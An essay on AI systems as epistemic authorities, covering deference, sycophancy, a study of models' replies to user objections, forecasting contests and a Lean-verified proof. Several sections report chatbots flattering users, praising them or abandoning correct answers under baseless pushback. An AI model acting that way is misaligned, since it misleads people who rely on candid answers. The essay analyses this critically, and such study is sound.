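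Chan is right about the typical exchange, but it involves more people than he allows. A language model indirectly connects its user with the millions of people who wrote the text it was trained on, much as a market connects buyers with growers they will never meet. However, the user can't tell whose writing a given sentence draws on, and so can't apply any of Mößner and Kitcher's social markers to the writers.

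People also repeat chatbots' answers to others. The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* is the transcript of a 2025 panel at which Shirky described using AI privately and then telling others what ChatGPT had answered. He expected AI for whole groups to come next, including systems that take into account that all their users belong to one group, such as the Girl Scouts or the Nazi Party. Such a system could bring out disagreements within the group or hide them, and he thought the market would reward hiding them. Hiding them would supply the shared answers that chatbots now lack, but it would also make a reference group's errors harder for its members to notice.

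### Authority before a track record

In *I, chatbot*, an essay published in the Yale Alumni Magazine no later than 7 January 2026, Shirky writes that students already regard ChatGPT as an authority, a status that "the far more reliable Wikipedia" took over a decade to reach. He attributes this to ChatGPT's conversational form. Versions of the underlying model had been available for months without attracting much interest, but OpenAI had a million users within a week of adding a chat window. Shirky thinks people find it almost impossible not to treat software that talks as if it can think, so they grant it an "unearned sense of authority, consistency, and even care".

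The speed of adoption is weaker evidence than he suggests, since many of that first million were presumably just playing. Opacity, as well as conversation, could give a chatbot authority before its results do. The anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari argue in The Conversation's *The GPT Oracle* (2026) that people grant AI authority partly because they can't see how it reaches an answer. Oracles and diviners have long used random procedures, such as opening the Bible to an arbitrary page, and the mystery made the answers seem disinterested. Keane and Tewari draw this analogy without testing it, but if they are right, opacity can attract the trust that Mößner and Kitcher would expect it to discourage.

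Chatbots are also prone to sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when this makes answers less accurate. Shirky blames training on human feedback. He told the panel that people prefer to hear that they are right, so their ratings led the models to flatter them. Ratings from rational truth-seekers would have pushed the models towards accuracy and admitting ignorance. The moderator, Mike Masnick, said that newer models did this less. Shirky replied that when OpenAI launched the less flattering ChatGPT 5, users objected so strongly that within 72 hours the company said it would bring the old version back.

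Flattery doesn't explain the errors about voting, because a wrong deadline is no more pleasing than the right one. It does more damage where users have no outside check on the answer. Shirky's second step relies on people's own judgement of the results, and training on human feedback teaches chatbots to give answers that people judge favourably. Someone who misses a deadline will find out that the date was wrong, but someone who is told that a mediocre essay is brilliant may conclude that the chatbot is a good judge of writing.

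This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 essay, in which authority was only a social agreement. By that reasoning, ChatGPT is an authority once students agree to treat it as one. A vice provost's objection would show only that vice provosts don't share the agreement, and it is hard to see how the authority could be unearned.

The most charitable reading is that "unearned" describes how the agreement came about. In the 2009 account, good results came before trust. On this reading, chatbots have real authority, but people began to trust the software because it talked, before they had found out how often it was right.

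That makes the two essays consistent, but it means that somebody has to check the results to say whether a group's trust is earned, which is a judgement about the source as well as the group. The professors who said that Wikipedia hadn't earned its place were therefore making a claim about Wikipedia after all, and Shirky needed to show that they were wrong. It also means that trust that was unearned at first can become earned later. Regular users have had up to four years to learn where chatbots fail, so some of their trust may now rest on experience.

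### Oracles and second opinions

Narayanan expects chatbots to follow something like Shirky's original sequence. He told the conference that as chatbots become more accurate, many people could come to treat them as a "truth oracle", the default place to settle factual questions, just as Wikipedia went from suspect to respectable. His children, who are in elementary school, may never experience chatbots' fabrications as adults have. He put the shift about a decade away and said it was neither inevitable nor necessarily good. Lichtenberg writes that 10% of Americans already use chatbots this way, but the Pew figure behind that claim is the share who use them for emotional support or companionship.

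Narayanan gives who is running for office as an example of a question that people will increasingly take to chatbots. Chatbots often got this question wrong when the Washington Post asked them. If he is right about the trend, people will come to ask chatbots about elections almost automatically, and answers about obscure local races may be the last to become reliable.

In *Power to the laypeople!*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that chatbots will weaken the authority of experts. He says experts have "intellectual market power", meaning that they can oversell their claims because the public can't easily check them. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 on the strength of very poor studies. In the first, treatment wasn't randomly assigned, and the final analysis left out several treated patients who had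 done badly. The second had 80 treated patients and no control group. Few viewers could have known this when Raoult cited his standing as a scientist on television. Now they can ask a chatbot, and when Page asked one about the drug, it gave a clear answer in plain English.

The chatbot had an easy question, because by 2026 other scientists had settled the matter and the first paper had been retracted. Asking it in March 2020 would have been the real test. Even then, a model with access to the studies could have pointed out the missing control group, which most television interviewers failed to do, so Page has a point. The public can't easily check a chatbot either, but people can ask several, an option that those who heard Raoult on television didn't have.

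Page acknowledges that language models can lean left and that human feedback may add to the slant. Sycophancy threatens the argument more directly, because the argument depends on a companion that works for its user and gives candid assessments. Page asked neutrally whether the treatment worked and was worth taking. Someone who already believed Raoult would be more likely to ask why the medical establishment was suppressing a cure.

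## How far should a person defer to an AI system?

Suppose a man who believes Didier Raoult's claim that hydroxychloroquine works against COVID-19 asks a chatbot about it, and the answer contradicts him. He can give up his opinion, ignore the chatbot or settle somewhere in between. Philosophers have long debated the same choice for patients who disagree with their doctors. They call the doctor an epistemic authority, meaning someone much better placed than the patient to know the truth about a subject. They disagree about whether software can be one.

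### Authority without beliefs

The usual argument against treating language models as authorities is that an authority must know or understand far more than a novice, that knowing something involves believing it, and that the models have no beliefs. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi sets out this argument in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), a reply to Rico Hauswald's article *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). Hauswald saw three ways to respond, which were to deny that the models are authorities, credit them with beliefs, or change the definition of authority, and he chose the last. On his account, as Mizrahi quotes it, deferring to a model means taking its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to believe them. The outputs can serve this purpose if they are reliably related to the truth, whether or not the model believes anything.

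Ian Bell objects in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, that this definition would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. The objection to the definition is fair, but anyone who wants to know the age should still count the rings. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini deny in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems can have genuine expertise. According to a summary by Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they still allow AI a weak authority in certain contexts.

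Mizrahi argues that language models are "bullshit machines", which produce text with no regard for its truth, and that they can't take responsibility for what they say. In the title of a reply published early in 2026 in the journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asked why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. It's a good question, since a thermometer is reliable and has no regard for the truth either. The point about responsibility is harder to dismiss. A careless doctor can lose her licence, which gives her a reason to take care and gives the patient somebody to blame.

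In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange adopts fellow philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an authority as someone you correctly believe to be much better placed than you on a subject, and able and willing to help. Under this definition, authority must be both accepted and deserved, whereas Shirky required only acceptance. Authority also depends on who is asking, so a chatbot could be an authority on tax for most people but not for a tax lawyer.

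### Replacing your own reasons

If some AI systems are authorities, one way to treat them is preemption, which means letting the authority's verdict replace your own reasons instead of adding it to them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends this view for human authorities. The main argument for it concerns track records. Suppose a source is right with probability $p$ and you are right with a lower probability $q$. If you use your own answer in a fraction $f$ of cases, picked without any special insight, the proportion you get right is

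$$p - f(p - q)$$

This is highest when $f$ is zero, so you do best by never overruling the source.

Weighing the two opinions doesn't change the answer in a simple case, but it does change how sure you should be. As an illustration, suppose that an AI is right 94% of the time on yes-or-no questions and you are right 70% of the time, with independent errors and nothing else to favour either answer. When you disagree, the odds that the AI is right are

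$$\frac{0.94/0.06}{0.70/0.30} \approx 6.7 \text{ to } 1$$

or about 87%. When you agree, the figure is about 97%. You should follow the AI both times, but a patient might reasonably want a second opinion before an operation at 87% and not at 97%. Someone who has set aside their own reasons can't tell these situations apart. This favours the total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict is one strong reason to weigh with your own.

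Lange reaches the same view through three objections to preemption, which he thinks apply more strongly to AI than to people. One is that authorities make mistakes and may not have considered something you know. An AI's good record can make it look infallible, so users assume it has already taken their reasons into account.

Preemption can also trap people who trust the wrong authority, because they have set aside the reasons that might have made them suspicious. Raoult's admirers would be an example. Lange thinks the trap is harder to escape with an AI because it doesn't show hesitation or self-doubt, as a struggling human expert might. This applies better to a program that reads scans than to a chatbot, which can produce plenty of hedges, though they may not appear where the answer is weak.

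His remaining objection is that a person who replaces reasons with an unexplained verdict may end up with no reasons at all. A doctor who accepts a program's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan mattered can't check it against the rest of the patient's history.

Lange overstates the case for preemption when he writes that AI authorities operate without social or economic pressures. The companies that make chatbots need to keep their users, and training on human feedback rewards flattery.

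His alternative is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in any of these circumstances:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- You have a reason of your own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

In practice this is close to preemption with exceptions, so its value depends on how well people recognise the exceptions.

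### Ninety ordinary cases and ten exceptions

In a made-up example, 90 out of 100 cases are ordinary, and the AI is right in 94% of them while you are right in 70%. The other 10 are exceptions, perhaps because you know something the AI doesn't. The AI is right in 50% of those and you are right in 80%.

| What you do | Correct answers out of 100, on average |
|---|---|
| Always use your own judgement | 71.0 |
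| Always defer to the AI | 89.6 |
| Override it in exactly the 10 exceptions | 92.6 |
| Override it in the 10 exceptions and 20 ordinary cases | 87.8 |

Overriding the system in every real exception and in no other case gains three correct answers. Adding twenty false alarms loses those three and nearly two more. With these numbers, overriding helps only if more than about 44% of your overrides are real exceptions. Exceptions make up only 10% of the cases, so you would have to be much better than chance at spotting them.

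Whether a layperson can do this varies with the kind of exception. A hospital can find out which uses of a scan-reading program have been tested in trials, but nobody has defined the limits of what a chatbot is good at. Lange admits that few current AI systems meet his requirements, which include sustained accuracy in a domain and some way for users to notice exceptions. He thinks narrow medical-imaging programs come close. That standard seems right for a diagnosis but too strict for everyday questions. Under the track-record argument, a chatbot only has to be right more often than the person asking, so someone who has no idea what the capital of Michigan is has good reason to rely on one that hasn't been through a clinical trial.

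Recurring errors are hard for one person to detect. Someone who checks ten answers from a system that is wrong 15% of the time has about a one in five chance of finding no mistakes. Published tests cover more answers, but rarely the exact question a user has in mind.

Users can easily find disagreement by asking a second chatbot, but then they have to choose between the two. Bell suggests treating the chatbots like human experts and checking their track records, their possible biases and whether other authorities agree. Track records are also a good guide to chatbots. Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence, because models trained on much the same text can share a mistake, just as copied web pages do. Bell thinks the differences between people and AI systems don't affect this problem, but common training data is surely one that does.

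People are best at recognising when they know something the AI doesn't. For example, a patient knows that she is allergic to penicillin and whether she told the system. Lange suggests that users in her position give the system the missing fact and ask again. This works if the model takes the fact into account, but a model trained to please users might change its answer merely because she objected.

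### Arguing back

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues studied how 14 models respond when users object to their answers. They prepared 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, divided equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice. After a model answered, the researchers sent a scripted objection, such as "That's completely false" or "You're not qualified to advise on this", in mild, medium and strong versions. The objections contained no real evidence and did not depend on whether the answer was right.

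Another language model sorted the resulting 32,340 replies into categories. To check the sorting, a human expert labelled 320 of them. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, abandoned it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. They varied widely, with GPT-5.2 abandoning its claim 0.8% of the time and a small DeepSeek model 40% of the time.

Nearly all the models were polite. They apologised to the user, praised them or agreed with them in 85% of replies. A third of replies contained an explicit apology. The models kept their original claim in 59% of those replies, compared with 68% of replies without an apology. An apology is therefore very weak evidence that the model has changed its answer, and a hurried user could easily mistake it for a correction.

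About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct, so the objections to them were nearly always mistaken and the models were usually right to stand firm. Someone following Lange's advice needs to know whether models give way to good objections, but the study can't show this because the researchers didn't make any.

Models referred users to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies on health advice and 49% on legal advice, but in only 14% on political advice. Alnasser and colleagues think referrals depend more on whether a recognised professional exists than on the stakes alone. If so, a referral to a doctor isn't evidence that the model is weak on that question, and the lack of a referral is no reason for confidence in the answer.

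The results are limited because the models had no search tools, each faced a single objection, and their makers have since released newer models. The human coders also agreed only moderately on whether a model had kept or softened a claim, so that distinction is rough.

### Reasons on display

Many chatbots now show steps of apparent reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The patient with the allergy could check these steps for any mention of it. But Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) that showing the steps encourages people to defer when they shouldn't.

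One argument is that the reasoning steps a chatbot displays resemble a person thinking aloud, which leads users to see the system as a thinker. That alone isn't enough to make them defer to it, since people know their neighbours can think and still wouldn't ask most of them to work out a drug dose. But people also expect machines to be precise and objective, and the combination makes a chatbot look like a better thinker than they are. They may then assume that a system that does one task well can do related ones, for instance that a program good at finding pneumonia on chest scans is good at diagnosis in general. The displayed steps are often only a summary, and they may not match the computation that produced the answer.

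The paper contains no new data and relies on clinical studies by other researchers. It calls the evidence about general use "largely anecdotal". In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, Xu and colleagues found that lay participants who saw AI explanations became more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong advice. In another study, some participants who saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". These findings make the argument plausible, but explanations attached to medical advice may not affect people the way a chatbot's running commentary does.

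Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. This goes too far, because without reasons the patient has little chance of noticing that the chatbot ignored her allergy. She can judge the stated reasons on their merits without assuming that they describe how the software reached its answer. But judging them takes some knowledge of the subject, which is probably why the doctors did better. Laypeople therefore need checks that someone else can carry out for them.

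### Scored forecasts

A forecasting contest is one such check. Forecasters give a probability before anyone knows the answer, and the organisers score it once the outcome is known. A model can't have memorised the result, and flattering the organisers wouldn't improve its score.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that use AI models to forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the score is in essence

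$$100 \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}\right)$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged about −20. A gap of that size means, for example, that the professionals gave the true outcome a 61% chance when the bots gave it 50%. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reported that on questions from May to August 2026 the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate test called ForecastBench, also concluded in 2026 that AI models had probably drawn level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

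A professional forecaster shouldn't replace her own forecast with the bots' just because they forecast as well as professionals do. Most other people forecast much worse than professionals, so the argument for deferring to those with better track records applies to the bots too.

The contest evidence applies only to questions like those in the contest, which ask whether a clearly defined event will happen within a few months. A good record there doesn't carry over to medical advice or history. The score is also an average over 297 questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 round, so it can hide a weakness on a particular topic. The ten best of the 173 bots in that round may well forecast better than the chatbot on somebody's phone.

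A good forecasting score doesn't show that the AI worked anything out for itself. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they saw when forecasting, and none demonstrably beat it. On those questions, a person could have done about as well by copying the price.

### A proof in 17 million lines

Mathematicians can sometimes check an AI's reasons completely. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second without sleeping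 would need more than six months to read it, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

They could do this because Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. The author states a theorem in Lean's formal language and supplies the steps, however they were found. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. A gap in Claude's reasoning would have made the check fail, however convincing the surrounding text. This spares mathematicians much of the repeated manual checking that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes, in which one tiny error can invalidate a proof that seemed complete.

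The makers of Lean advertise that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". This holds for the steps, provided that the kernel has no bugs. Keeping it small makes bugs easier to find, and checking a proof with other programs guards against any that remain. But no kernel can tell whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on one formal statement, written for Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib. In ordinary notation it is

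$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\zeta$ is Riemann's zeta function and $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is the real part of the complex number $s$. Suppose that somebody had carelessly written that the real part lies between 0 and 1. The kernel would accept a correct proof of that statement too, but mathematicians have known the result since the 1890s. People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are far shorter than the proof.

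Someone who can't read Lean still has to trust the people who certified the proof. But those people followed a known checking procedure, a social marker in Mößner and Kitcher's sense, and outsiders can repeat it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated it, and in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) he also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the original.
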